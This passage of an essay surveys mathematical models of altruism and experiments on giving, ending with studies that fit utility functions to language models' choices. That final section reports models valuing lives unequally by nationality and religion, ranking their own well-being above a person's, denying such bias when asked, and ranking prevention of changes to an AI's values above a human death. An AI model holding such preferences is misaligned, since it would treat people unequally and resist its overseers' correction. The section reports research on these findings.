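If B cooperates, A also prefers to cooperate when guilt is above 1/3. If B defects, A prefers to defect however strong the guilt is, because cooperating alone would leave A behind. So when both players have guilt above 1/3, the dilemma becomes a game with two equilibria, as in the forum writer's version where selfless people get angry at being cheated. If envy and guilt are both 0.6, A has to be more than 78 per cent sure that B will cooperate before cooperating is worth the risk.

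We can also read this model as an altruism weight that switches sign. When A is ahead, the formula becomes (1 − g)x + gy, so the weight is g/(1 − g), which reaches the same threshold as before, 1/2, when g = 1/3. When A is behind, the weight is −e/(1 + e), and A would give up some of its own payoff to reduce B's. The model requires A's and B's payoff levels to be comparable, since adding 10 to all of B's payoffs would put A behind in every outcome, and no amount of guilt would then make A cooperate. Collins describes a model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin as more flexible. It also has separate weights for being ahead and behind, but both can be positive, and if both are above 1/2, cooperation is dominant again.

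David Levine's 1998 model makes A's weight depend on what kind of person B is. Each player has a fixed coefficient between −1 and 1, from spiteful to altruistic. If A's coefficient is c_A and B's is c_B, A's weight on B's payoff is

(c_A + λc_B)/(1 + λ)

where λ, between 0 and 1, says how much A cares about B's character. Suppose c_A is 0.6 and λ is 0.5. If B's coefficient is also 0.6, A's weight is 0.6 and A cooperates. If B is selfish, with a coefficient of 0, A's weight drops to 0.4 and A defects. A who doesn't know B's character has to use an average, and in our table A cooperates if B's expected coefficient is above 0.3. Anything that reveals B's character can then change what A does, even if it changes nobody's payoffs.

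### Logarithms and proportional fairness

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, replace the payoffs with their logarithms:

U_A = log x + a log y

This ranks outcomes as the constant-elasticity formula does when q approaches 0. With a weight of 1, it also selects what engineers who allocate network capacity call a *proportionally fair* outcome, meaning that switching to any alternative produces percentage gains and losses that add up to zero or less.

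Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when A can't gain by defecting against a cooperator. Xu and colleagues show that this requires a weight of at least

(log T − log R)/(log R − log S)

Only positive numbers have logarithms, and our table contains a 0, so we add 1 to every payoff. The lone defector then gets 4, mutual cooperators 3, mutual defectors 2 and the lone cooperator 1. The threshold is now about 0.26, roughly half the threshold for the weighted sum. Defecting against a cooperator raises A's payoff by only a third and cuts B's by two thirds, so a little concern for B is enough to stop A from defecting.

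The formula applies only when B cooperates. If B defects, cooperating halves A's payoff and doubles B's, so A cooperates only with a weight above 1. With weights between 0.26 and 1, mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium too. These thresholds depend on the constant added to the payoffs. Adding 10 instead of 1 would make them about 0.44 and 0.57, and with larger constants both approach 1/2. Rescaling B's payoffs, however, makes no difference, since it only adds a constant to their logarithms.

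Xu and colleagues also trained artificial agents with this kind of utility in CleanUp, a game in which seven agents collect apples. The apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty, but an agent can't pick apples while cleaning it. Each agent's objective was the logarithm of its own expected long-run reward, plus the altruism weight times the logarithms of the others'. During training, an apple counted for more if it went to an agent with a low expected reward. Because the logarithms apply to long-run totals rather than single rewards, agents can take turns without any loss of fairness.

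With a weight of 1, these agents ended up eating about 120 apples per episode in total, divided fairly evenly among them. Agents trained on the plain sum of everyone's rewards ate about 40 in total. Only two of them learned to harvest, and the Gini coefficient (0 for perfect equality, close to 1 for extreme inequality) was near 0.8.

The sum ranks 120 apples above 40, so this result doesn't show that maximising a sum leads to fewer apples. The agents trained on the sum learned badly. Xu and colleagues suggest that each agent's training signal came largely from apples that others had picked, which had little to do with its own actions. They also say that agents trained on the plain sum might do better with newer training methods.

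The logarithmic agents also did best as a group with a weight below 1. With the more stable of two training methods, the best weight was 0.7 and the worst was 1. At 0.2, the agents were less inclined to coordinate on cleaning. Xu and colleagues have no proof that training converges to an equilibrium, and they point out that apples grew back too quickly for seven agents to face real scarcity. The experiment therefore hardly tested how such agents share when there isn't enough for everyone.

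### B's personal payoff or B's all-in utility

In all of these formulas, A cares about what B gets for B's own sake. But B may care about other people too. Suppose B is hungry but would rather see her child eat, and A has a sandwich to give her. A will want B to eat the sandwich herself if A cares about B's personal payoff, but will be glad to see her give it to the child if A cares about B's all-in utility, which includes her concern for the child.

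Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, call the first attitude *specific altruism* and the second *general altruism*. Both respect B's preferences about her own outcomes, unlike paternalistic altruism, in which A cares about B's outcomes but ignores her preferences. Simon, Saari and Keller prefer general altruism because it captures B's preferences more fully, and because A may find it more natural to think about B's overall well-being than about one part of it.

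Bell and Keeney (2009), in *Altruistic Utility Functions for Joint Decisions*, warn against confusing personal and altruistic utilities when people decide together. Simon and colleagues report that Bell and Keeney recommend using only personal utilities. In their example of a couple having dinner, if B enjoys her meal, A is happier, which makes B happier, and so on without end. They regard this as double counting.

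The regress has a simple solution, though. Suppose that

U_A = x + aU_B and U_B = y + bU_A

Replacing U_B in the first equation gives U_A = x + ay + abU_A. We can move the last term to the left and divide by 1 − ab, which gives

U_A = (x + ay)/(1 − ab)

Tracing the couple's happiness round by round gives the same result. Each full round multiplies the effect by *ab*, and the sum 1 + ab + (ab)² + … equals 1/(1 − ab) if *ab* is less than 1.

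Dividing by a positive number doesn't change any ranking, so A makes the same choices as if A gave B's personal payoff a weight of *a*, and still cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma when *a* is above 1/2. This differs from the earlier mistake of adding part of B's all-in utility to A's all-in utility, which raised a weight of 0.3 to about 0.55. Here A starts from A's own personal payoff, and solving the equations together determines the rest.

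Bell and Keeney's worry is more serious if someone adds up people's all-in utilities. When both weights equal *a*, the couple's total is (x + y)/(1 − a). With weights of 1/2, the couple's personal payoffs count twice as much as those of two strangers who don't care about each other, so a planner who used these totals would favour people because others care about them.

The same words can also mean different things under the two kinds of altruism. Suppose A and B each say they give half their concern to themselves and half to the other. If they mean personal payoffs, the altruism weight is 1, and both cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. If they mean all-in utilities, A's utility is half of x plus half of U_B. Solving this together with B's equation gives A a utility of two thirds of x plus one third of y. The altruism weight is then 1/2, and A is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

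The regress of mutual concern does not make two people want the same things either. Simon and colleagues show that in this additive model, A and B will never have identical altruistic value functions if their personal preferences ever differ.

### When the regress explodes

If *ab* is 1 or more, each round adds at least as much as the one before. Simon and colleagues discuss an example from David Pearce, as does *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020), in which each person gives the other's all-in utility a weight of 2. The equations still have a solution, U_A = −(x + 2y)/3, but it makes no sense, because mutual cooperation would be worth −2 to A and mutual defection −1. Two people who care deeply about each other would prefer the outcome that gives each of them a lower personal payoff. Pearce pointed out that no plausible process leads to this solution. If x falls by 1, U_A falls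 by 1, so U_B falls by 2, so U_A falls by another 4, and so on without limit.

If each person gives the other's utility a weight of 1, the equations may have no solution. For example, if U_A = 1 + U_B and U_B = 1 + U_A, each person has to be happier than the other. Curved functions can have several solutions. If each person's utility is the square root of the other's, both utilities can be 0 or both can be 1, so the same circumstances could leave both people miserable or both happy.

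One weight can exceed 1 as long as the product of the two stays below 1. For example, a parent can give a child's all-in utility a weight of 2 if the child gives the parent's a weight of 0.3. But if two people each care more about the other than about themselves, all-in utilities can't represent both preferences, because both weights would exceed 1 and so would their product. Personal payoffs can represent them as x + 2y and y + 2x.

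With more people, the weights form a table, and the condition applies to the table as a whole. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) uses the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices to study when such a table gives everyone a unique utility for each way of dividing goods. The table meets the condition if, for example, each person's weights on everyone else's utility add up to less than 1.

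In larger groups, concern can reach people nobody meant it for. Suppose that A cares about B, B cares about C, and C, whose personal payoff is *z*, cares about nobody else. Then U_B = y + bz, and

U_A = x + ay + abz

If A gives B's utility a weight of *a* = 1/2 and B gives C's utility a weight of *b* = 1/2, then A gives C's payoff a weight of *ab* = 1/4, even though A has no direct concern for C and may never meet C. A would give up one unit if C gained more than four. If C also gives A's utility a weight of *c*, this completes a loop, so the weight on every payoff is divided by 1 − *abc*, and *abc* has to stay below 1.

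Ill will spreads in the same way. If B puts a weight of −1/2 on C, A's weight on C becomes −1/4, and A will accept a loss to hurt C, a stranger, because it pleases B. If A cares only about B's personal payoff, A avoids this but also ignores B's wish to feed her child. To count B's kindness but not her spite, A needs a rule for which of B's concerns to include, and neither formula contains one.

Simon and colleagues also offer a version for groups, such as volunteers choosing their next activity. Each member cares about the group's success but not directly about the other members, and the group's success depends partly on how well each member is doing. This version needs far fewer weights. If ten members each give the group a weight of 0.5 and the group gives each member 0.1, the condition is that 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 must be less than 1. Each member then ends up caring a little about every other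 member.

### Love, hate and efficient equilibria

Ray and Vohra prove that when people care about one another's all-in utilities, every equilibrium is Pareto optimal under three conditions, whether people love each other, hate each other or do some of both. First, other people's actions affect you only through those people's utilities. Second, the system is coherent, which means that utilities don't grow without limit and that each combination of actions gives exactly one set of utilities, even when some people's utilities are held fixed. Third, each person's utility changes continuously with the others'.

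Suppose two people hate each other, so that U_A = x − U_B/2 and U_B = y − U_A/2, where x and y are their own payoffs. A controls only x, and B controls only y. Solving the equations shows that each does best by maximizing their own payoff. They can't both gain by accepting lower payoffs, because A would benefit only if y fell more than twice as far as x, and B only if x fell more than twice as far as y, which can't both happen at once.

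The result fails if the hatred is strong enough to break coherence. Ray and Vohra take their example from Ted Bergstrom, who imagined two feuding neighbours, Hatfield and McCoy. Each enjoys whiskey but gives the other's utility a weight of −2. Solving the equations gives U_A = (2y − x)/3, so each goes without whiskey, although both would be better off if both drank. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which drinking is the cooperative choice.

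The theorem doesn't cover the original prisoner's dilemma, because B's move changes A's personal payoff directly. Ray and Vohra show that we can rewrite the game so that B's move affects A only through B's utility, but any such version violates either coherence or continuity. Their theorem is therefore consistent with two altruists with weights of 1/4 still ending up at (1, 1).

### Dilemmas that altruism creates

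Too much altruism can also cause a dilemma. Suppose that yielding costs the person who yields 2 and gives the other person 1.

| | B yields | B doesn't yield |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | (−1, −1) | (−2, 1) |
| A doesn't yield | (1, −2) | (0, 0) |

Two selfish people don't yield, and each gets 0. If A and B care only about each other's personal payoffs, each yields no matter what the other does, because yielding gives the other person one more unit. Both end up with −1. Each would have preferred (0, 0), where the *other* person is better off, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

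The example has to be about personal payoffs. If A cared only about B's all-in utility and B only about A's, the equations would be U_A = U_B and U_B = U_A, which any pair of equal numbers satisfies. As Simon and colleagues note, these equations don't determine how well either person is doing.

With a weighted sum, A makes a sacrifice when *a*, the weight A puts on B's welfare, is greater than the cost to A divided by the benefit to B. Here that ratio is 2, so only someone with a weight above 2 makes the sacrifice. If both people make sacrifices with a ratio above 1, both end up worse off. Two people with equal weights above 1 will therefore sometimes make sacrifices that harm them both, while two people with equal weights below 1 will sometimes refuse sacrifices that would have benefited them both.

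Equal concern for both people avoids both mistakes, and Tilley describes it as a remedy for the dilemma, though a very tenuous one. If A and B each give half their concern to their own payoff and half to the other's, measured on matching scales, they rank all outcomes the same way and can't be in a prisoner's dilemma. But a small change brings the dilemma back. In Tilley's example, each player gives 45 per cent of their concern to their own payoff and 55 per cent to the other's, which is an altruism weight of about 1.2. Each gets $20 if neither makes a sacrifice and $19 if both do, while a lone giver gets nothing and the other person gets $40. Giving is then worth 22 instead of 20 if the other doesn't give, and 19 instead of 18 if the other does, so both give and each ends up with a dollar less than if neither had.

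Even altruists who weigh both players' payoffs equally can do worse than egoists. In another of Tilley's games, each player gets $9 if both make the same choice. If they choose differently, the one who picked C gets $10 and the one who picked D gets nothing. Egoists both pick C and get $9 each. The altruists are just as happy if both pick D as if both pick C, so neither can tell what the other will do, and they may choose differently and get only $10 between them.

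### Agents coupled to a partner's needs

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested whether an artificial agent needs a term for its partner's welfare to act prosocially, or whether seeing the partner's need is enough. Their agents are *homeostatic*: each tries to keep an internal state, such as its energy, close to a set point. An agent's *drive* measures how far this state is from the set point, and the agent gets a reward whenever its drive falls.

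The simplest environment imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to the other agent, the Partner, who can't do anything. Each agent's energy is high or low. If it is high, it has a 10 per cent chance of turning low at each step, and it then stays low until the agent eats. The episode ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row. Yoshida and Man compared four conditions.

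| Condition | Possessor sees the Partner's energy | Possessor's drive |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Its own |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | Its own |
| Affective empathy | No | Its own plus 0.5 × the Partner's |
| Full empathy | Yes | Its own plus 0.5 × the Partner's |

The coupled drive is x + ay with a weight of 0.5, applied to the Partner's personal state. An agent's own drive is about 3 when its energy is low and close to 0 when it is high. If the Possessor has high energy and the Partner low energy, passing the food lowers the Partner's drive by almost 3, with a 10 per cent risk that the Possessor's own drive rises by the same amount. A Possessor that looks one step ahead will therefore help if the weight is above about 0.1. If both have low energy, a Possessor with a weight of 0.5 feeds itself first.

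Possessors without coupling rarely passed food, even when they could see the Partner's energy, and episodes stayed short. With coupling, both agents stayed alive much longer. Coupled Possessors that couldn't see the Partner's energy passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it. Those that could see the Partner's energy passed food more selectively, when it was low.

The failure of observation alone isn't surprising in this environment. Yoshida and Man show beforehand that eating is always best for a Possessor that cares only about its own energy, and seeing the Partner's hunger doesn't change that. The pattern was the same when the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares, and when both agents could move around a field. The field is a somewhat better test because an agent that runs low on energy or has an accident there can't move until its partner feeds it. A habit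 of helping might therefore have benefited even selfish agents, but they didn't learn one.

In a further experiment, the Possessor saw only the Partner's outward "expression", not its energy. The expression was five numbers that a fixed function computed from the Partner's internal state. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expressions, then applied the same method to the Partner. On the row of squares, coupled agents that learned this way kept both agents alive for an average of about 2,100 to 2,800 steps, compared with about 350 for agents that used the expressions only as information.

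Coupled agents with an untrained decoder still managed about 1,100 to 1,600 steps. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and can't yet fully explain it. The results varied widely between runs, so the benefit of a trained decoder is less certain than the benefit of coupling.

The decoding works because both agents turn energy into expressions in exactly the same way. Harsanyi assumed this kind of similarity between people in order to compare their feelings, but here the programmers built it in. They also measured both agents' drives on the same scale, so the weight of 0.5 has a definite meaning, which it would lack if the agents had different bodies.

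## Whether people's choices about others fit one utility function

Each formula for altruism assumes a particular form for A's utility function. Economists can also test whether *any* function U(x, y) fits A's choices. They have A divide money with B under many budgets, each with a different price of giving, and check whether A's choices contradict one another.

Suppose A has 60 tokens and can keep them or pass them to B. Under the first budget, a token is worth 2 points if A keeps it and 1 point if A passes it on, so A gives up two points for each point B gets. The second budget reverses the values, so A gives up only half a point for each point B gets.

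| | First budget | Second budget |
|---|---|---|
| What A does | Keeps 10 tokens, passes 50 | Keeps 50 tokens, passes 10 |
| Resulting payoff pair | (20, 50) | (50, 20) |
| Payoff pair if A had kept 30 tokens | (60, 30) | (30, 60) |

Under the first budget, A chose (20, 50) over (60, 30), giving up 40 so that the other player got 20 more. But (60, 30) is better for both players than (50, 20), so if A likes either player to have more, U(20, 50) must be higher than U(50, 20). Under the second budget, A chose (50, 20) over (30, 60), declining to give up 20 so that the other player would get 40 more. Since (30, 60) is better for both players than (20, 50), U(50, 20) must be higher than U(20, 50). No utility function can satisfy both conditions.

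The general test is the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP. A directly reveals a preference for X over Y by choosing X when the budget also allowed Y. Such preferences can form a chain, from X to Y to Z. GARP requires that if a chain leads from X to Z, A never chooses Z from a budget that allowed X with something left over. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) restates Sydney Afriat's theorem that A's choices satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous utility function that rises with both payoffs fits them all. The test needs no common unit of welfare, because dividing all of B's numbers by four changes every budget and every choice in the same way and leaves any contradictions in place.

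### Giving at different prices

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, ran this test on 176 volunteers from economics courses. Each person split 40 to 100 tokens with an anonymous stranger under eight budgets, or eleven in the last session. These included the two budgets in the example. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters carried out one randomly chosen decision for each person.

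Only 18 people violated GARP or one of two stricter axioms, and most of these violations would have disappeared after a tiny change in one choice. To measure how serious a violation is, economists shrink all the budgets by the same proportion until the contradiction disappears. A person who needs no shrinking scores 1. A in the example scores 0.75, and the least consistent person in the experiment scored 0.83. Only three people scored below Andreoni and Miller's threshold of 0.95, so more than 98 per cent counted as consistent.

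Consistency would mean little if almost any choices passed the test. When Andreoni and Miller simulated people who chose at random, 78 per cent of them violated the axioms with eight budgets and 95 per cent with eleven. The 40 real participants who always kept everything couldn't fail the test, but 133 of the other 136 were also consistent by the 0.95 standard.

These people didn't all have the same utility function, however.

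| Type | Utility function | Exact fit | Exact fit or closest to this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | x | 40 people (23%) | 47% |
| Equaliser | The smaller of x and y | 25 people (14%) | 30% |
| Adder | x + y | 11 people (6%) | 22% |

The adders gave everything away when each point they gave up earned the other person more than one point, and kept everything when it earned less. The equalisers always chose equal payoffs. The forum writer's perfectly selfless player therefore exists, but is rare. The adders were also adding money, which already has a common unit.

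Andreoni and Miller's test assumes that people never want the stranger to have less. To check this, they gave 34 of the participants choices in which they could reduce both people's payoffs. In one, the participant had 10 tokens, the stranger had 130, and the participant could set the value of every token anywhere from 0 to 10 cents. Lowering the value from 10 cents to 6 would cut the participant's payoff from $1 to $0.60 and the stranger's from $13 to $7.80. Eight people lowered the value in at least one such choice, mostly when they had fewer tokens than the stranger. Four of the eight still chose consistently in a weaker sense that allows for jealousy, and the other four did not.

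Binmore complained that altruistic utility functions fail to predict what people do in new situations. Andreoni and Miller estimated functions for the people who fitted no type exactly, then used all the functions to predict the results of other experiments. They predicted that between 6 and 22 per cent of choices in an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment would be cooperative, and 20 per cent were. In games where people can pay into a fund that benefits everyone, their prediction roughly matched contributions in the first round, but people gave less in the last round, after they had gained experience. This partly answers Binmore's complaint, though the range for the prisoner's dilemma is wide and the functions don't account for the effect of experience.

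In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007) collected many more choices from each person by showing budgets as lines on a computer screen, so they could estimate each person's preferences separately instead of sorting people into groups. They concluded that the ordinary theory of consumer demand explains giving surprisingly well, and they found the same range of types, from selfish people to adders and equalisers. They also had each person, A, divide money among themselves and two others, B and C. This separates how much A cares about other people from how A trades off B's payoff against C's. Choices that only divide money between A and B can't reveal that trade-off.

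Exact consistency is much harder to maintain over more choices. *GARP-EFM* (2026) trains a forecasting model on a dataset of purchases under 50 budgets, in which only 20 of 154 consumers satisfied GARP exactly. Researchers with a long record of people's giving therefore need to measure how close each person comes to consistency, and the share who pass depends on the threshold they choose.

### People who avoid the request

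In all these experiments, people had to decide how much to give. The results look different when they can avoid the decision.

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, asked people to divide $10 with a stranger, then let them take $9 instead. If they did, the stranger got nothing and never learned that there had been $10 to divide. About a third of participants took the $9.

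No plausible utility function over payoff pairs would lead someone to leave the game with (9, 0). A person who wanted more money could have stayed and taken (10, 0), and a person who wanted to help the stranger could have chosen (9, 1). Inequity aversion doesn't explain leaving either, since (9, 1) is more equal and gives the person the same amount. Almost nobody paid to leave when the stranger would never find out about the game anyway, which suggests that people left to avoid disappointing someone who might expect a gift.

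In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), people could stay ignorant of what their choice would do to someone else. Player A chooses between $6 and $5. In one version, player B gets $1 if A takes the $6 and $5 if A takes the $5. In the other, B's payoffs are swapped. The two versions are equally likely, and A can click a button to find out for free which one applies. If A prefers (5, 5) to (6, 1), where A's payoff is listed first, clicking is better than taking the $6 blindly, because A can then choose (5, 5) in the first version and still get (6, 5) in the second. Many people nevertheless didn't click, and fair choices were less common than when everyone could see B's payoffs.

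We can't conclude anything from one person not clicking, because a selfish person has no use for the information. But the difference between the groups implies that some people who would have chosen the fair division if they had seen both payoffs took advantage of not seeing them. In later experiments, many people looked at the other person's payoffs after they had decided but not before, and some paid to remain ignorant.

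Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2006), in *Sorting, Prices, and Social Preferences*, let people choose whether to enter a game in which they could share. Fewer people shared when they could avoid the game for free. Suppose A would choose (8, 2) in the game but takes (10, 0) when offered the chance to stay out. Since (10, 0) was also available in the game, A ranks the same two payoff pairs differently inside and outside it. Paying people to enter brought in more people, but mainly the least generous sharers. When entering was costly, fewer people entered, but those who did shared generously. So two people who give the same amount when asked may feel quite differently about being asked.

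People also give less when not even the experimenter can tell who gave what. Andreoni and Miller note two experiments with this design, in which people gave away an average of 9 and 15 per cent. In Andreoni and Miller's own experiment, the average was 23 per cent when each point given up added one point for the recipient.

### Adding the circumstances to the utility function

These experiments refute the claim that people's choices depend only on how much money each person ends up with, but people could still have a single utility function. A's utility might also depend on what B expects, what A knows, or who will find out. In that case, (9, 0) after a quiet exit is a different outcome from (9, 0) after a refusal.

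Andreoni and Miller similarly propose a utility function U(x, y; c), where *c* describes the circumstances, such as the rules, the anonymity or how the experimenter presents the choice. Their results show that people are consistent while *c* stays fixed, but they leave the question of how preferences shift when *c* changes to future work.

The richer function is harder to test because we can use GARP to find a contradiction in A's choices only by comparing options across budgets. If we describe every occasion in so much detail that each has its own *c*, no two budgets share an option, and any set of choices satisfies GARP.

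We can avoid this by deciding in advance which circumstances may matter. If people leave the $10 game because they don't want to disappoint the stranger, they should stop leaving when the stranger can't find out, and they did. If some people share only because the situation puts pressure on them, paying people to enter should attract reluctant sharers, and it did. We can also hold *c* fixed, change the price of giving and run the GARP test again. It would count against the richer theory if people then made inconsistent choices, or if someone paid to leave even when leaving changed nothing that matters under the theory.

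With a richer utility function, we might predict A's behaviour very well and still not know whether A cares about B. If A gives B $2 only to avoid B's disappointment, hiding the game from B would serve A just as well, even though B would rather have the money.

### One utility or several

Some critics argue that a single utility function leaves out something important even when it fits a person's choices. In *Rational Fools* (1977), which distinguishes sympathy from commitment, Amartya Sen objected that economists use one ranking to describe a person's choices, welfare, interests and moral views. He suggested that we also need rankings of rankings, to describe someone who acts on one set of preferences but thinks another would be morally better. In *Plural Utility* (1981), he argued that utility itself may have several components.

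Howard Margolis proposed a more definite theory in *Selfishness, Altruism, and Rationality* (1982). In it, each person has one utility for their own interests and another for the interests of their group. They give the next dollar to the group if its value to the group, divided by its value to themselves, is greater than a weight W. W rises as they give away more of what they have, so people who have already done their share are less willing to give more.

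Suppose W is eight times the fraction of income that A has already given away, and that a dollar is always worth twice as much to the group as to A. A gives until W reaches 2, which happens at a quarter of A's income. If a dollar is instead worth four times as much to the group as to A, A gives half. But a single utility function in which A's concern for the group falls as A gives more can produce the same gifts. If we see only how A divides money at different prices, we can't tell whether A has two utilities and a rule for combining them or a single utility function.

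Amitai Etzioni argued in *The Case for a Multiple-Utility Conception* (1986) that pleasure and moral duty are sources of value that can't be reduced to each other. He thought that if economists stretch "utility" to cover every motive, the word stops explaining anything. Timothy Brennan replied in *A Methodological Assessment of Multiple Utility Frameworks* (1989). He called the idea that a chooser can rank all the available actions the "single utility assumption", and found it hard to see what choosing could mean without such a ranking.

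Brennan's reply is a strong point about method. A theory with two utilities needs a rule for cases where they conflict. If the rule always gives consistent answers, one function will fit the resulting choices, and if there is no rule, the theory doesn't predict what A will do. But the reply assumes that A can rank every pair of options, and an agent who has to act can choose between options it can't rank. The reply also covers only the prediction of choices. Sen and Etzioni want to know why A acts and whether A is better off for it, and two people with the same all-in utility could differ on both. The experiments with exits partly support Sen and Etzioni, because they reveal a difference between willing and reluctant givers that can't be seen when everyone has to stay in the game. But the evidence for this difference is further choices, which Brennan can put into a single, more detailed ranking.

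### Language models' choices about people's lives

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues fitted utility functions to the choices of 23 large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They gave each model pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked which it preferred. The model had to answer A or B. They repeated each question and presented the outcomes in both orders.

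They then assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1/2, for example, the model chooses the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time. The size of a gap between utilities therefore reflects how reliably the model chooses one outcome over the other, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's method uses lotteries. Mazeika and colleagues also asked about lotteries, and found that the more capable a model was, the closer a lottery's fitted utility came to its expected utility.

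More capable models were also more consistent. The largest models preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples. Fixed preferences assigned at random would produce such cycles in a quarter of triples.

To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of them and fitted the curve

U(N) = *a* ln N + *b*

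with separate values of *a* and *b* for each country. They could then calculate how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, treated roughly ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives as equal to one atheist life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny favouring one country's people if asked directly.

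These exchange rates don't depend on the unit of utility, but they magnify small differences. If *a* is 1 for both countries, a ten-to-one rate corresponds to a gap of only 2.3 in *b*, and changing the gap by 0.7 doubles or halves the rate. The logarithm also makes saving 100 people instead of 10 as large an improvement as saving 10 instead of 1, which few people would accept as a view about the value of lives.

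Another problem is that a model has to choose even if it has no preference. GPT-4o often answered "A" to close questions whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues count this as indifference, and the fit improves when they average over the two orders. But a model that can't rank two outcomes might behave the same way. To tell the difference, researchers could improve one outcome slightly and see whether the model then chooses it reliably. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models' investment choices made good economic sense, but that the models often favoured one of two identical portfolios because of its label or position.

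Newer studies confirm that the choices fit a utility function. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven models' choices about policies and about saving the lives of people of different religions and nationalities, and of different animals. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94 per cent of the choices not used for fitting, and at least 89 per cent for every model and topic. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and again found more consistency in more capable models. But those choices were about the models' own work, not anyone's welfare.

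The fitted utilities are less stable when the setting changes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 50 outcomes, either directly or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order stayed almost the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings, partly because some comparisons are easy, such as saving a life against receiving money. But 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and the rankings of human lives and animals were among the least stable. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings.

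Trhlik and colleagues also divided the utility of one outcome by that of another and compared these ratios across settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest, though two settings typically differed by a factor of about 1.55. These ratios are harder to interpret than the changes in rank. A ratio of utilities needs a meaningful zero, so the researchers gave "no change" a utility of 0, and the ratio can become huge when the denominator is close to zero. If utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, the ratio also can't be read as a number of lives.

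Wording and circumstances also matter in other tests. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) concludes that moral tests with a single prompt are unreliable. In the footbridge dilemma, which asks whether to push one person to their death to save several others, the original wording made reasoning models look far less utilitarian than other wordings did. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before answering gave away more money when the researchers induced sadness, although the possible payoffs were the same. As with people, a utility function over payoffs alone is too simple. But Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether changing the setting alters a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wants written.

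It is also unclear how much these utilities affect anything else a model does. Zhou and Ackerman asked models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. If the models cared about the outcomes they had ranked highly, they might have produced better work for those outcomes. Judges who didn't know which outcome each piece was written for preferred the work for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

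Simply urging the models to try hard produced the preferred version 77 per cent of the time, so they could have done better work. Some consequences did affect their work, which got worse when winning would fund something clearly harmful. Training might have taught them to write equally well for any acceptable cause, in which case the result doesn't show that the rankings have no effect on behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman also cite experiments by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused. A biased exchange rate between lives may therefore matter more when a model advises someone whom to help than when it writes on behalf of people already chosen.

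## Several dimensions within one agent's welfare

So far, the number y has stood for everything that happens to B. An altruist might instead track B's health, income and freedom separately. This gives a *bundle*, a vector with one entry for each good in a single life, whereas a payoff pair has one entry for each agent. For example, if B has 5 units of health and 1 unit of income, B's bundle is (5, 1).

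The difference matters because all the dimensions in a bundle belong to one person. The payoffs in a pair go to two different people, so we can't use anyone's preferences about their own life to decide how many units for A are worth one unit for B. But B usually has a view about how much income a unit of B's own health is worth, and an altruist has an obvious reason to follow it.

A full description of an outcome needs both kinds of vector, in a table with a row for each person and a column for each good. The column totals alone don't show who has what. Suppose one person has 5 units of health and 1 of income, written (5, 1), and another has (1, 5). If they had (5, 5) and (1, 1) instead, the totals would still be 6 units of health and 6 of income, but one person would be short of both.

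### Leaving the dimensions unweighted

The best-known case for several dimensions is Amartya Sen's *capability approach*. Sen uses the term *functionings* for the things a person manages to do or be, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life. A person's *capability* is the range of combinations of functionings open to them. Someone who fasts may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the first could have eaten more, so their capabilities differ. Income is only a means to functionings, and people need different amounts of it to achieve the same ones. A person who uses a wheelchair may have to spend more than others to get around equally well.

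One reason not to reduce all this to a single number is that people adapt. Someone who has been poor or ill for years may have learned to expect little and report being content, and a measure of satisfaction would count them as well off. Another reason is that people disagree about the weights. Even equal weights aren't neutral, because the result depends on the units, just as the altruist's sum did.

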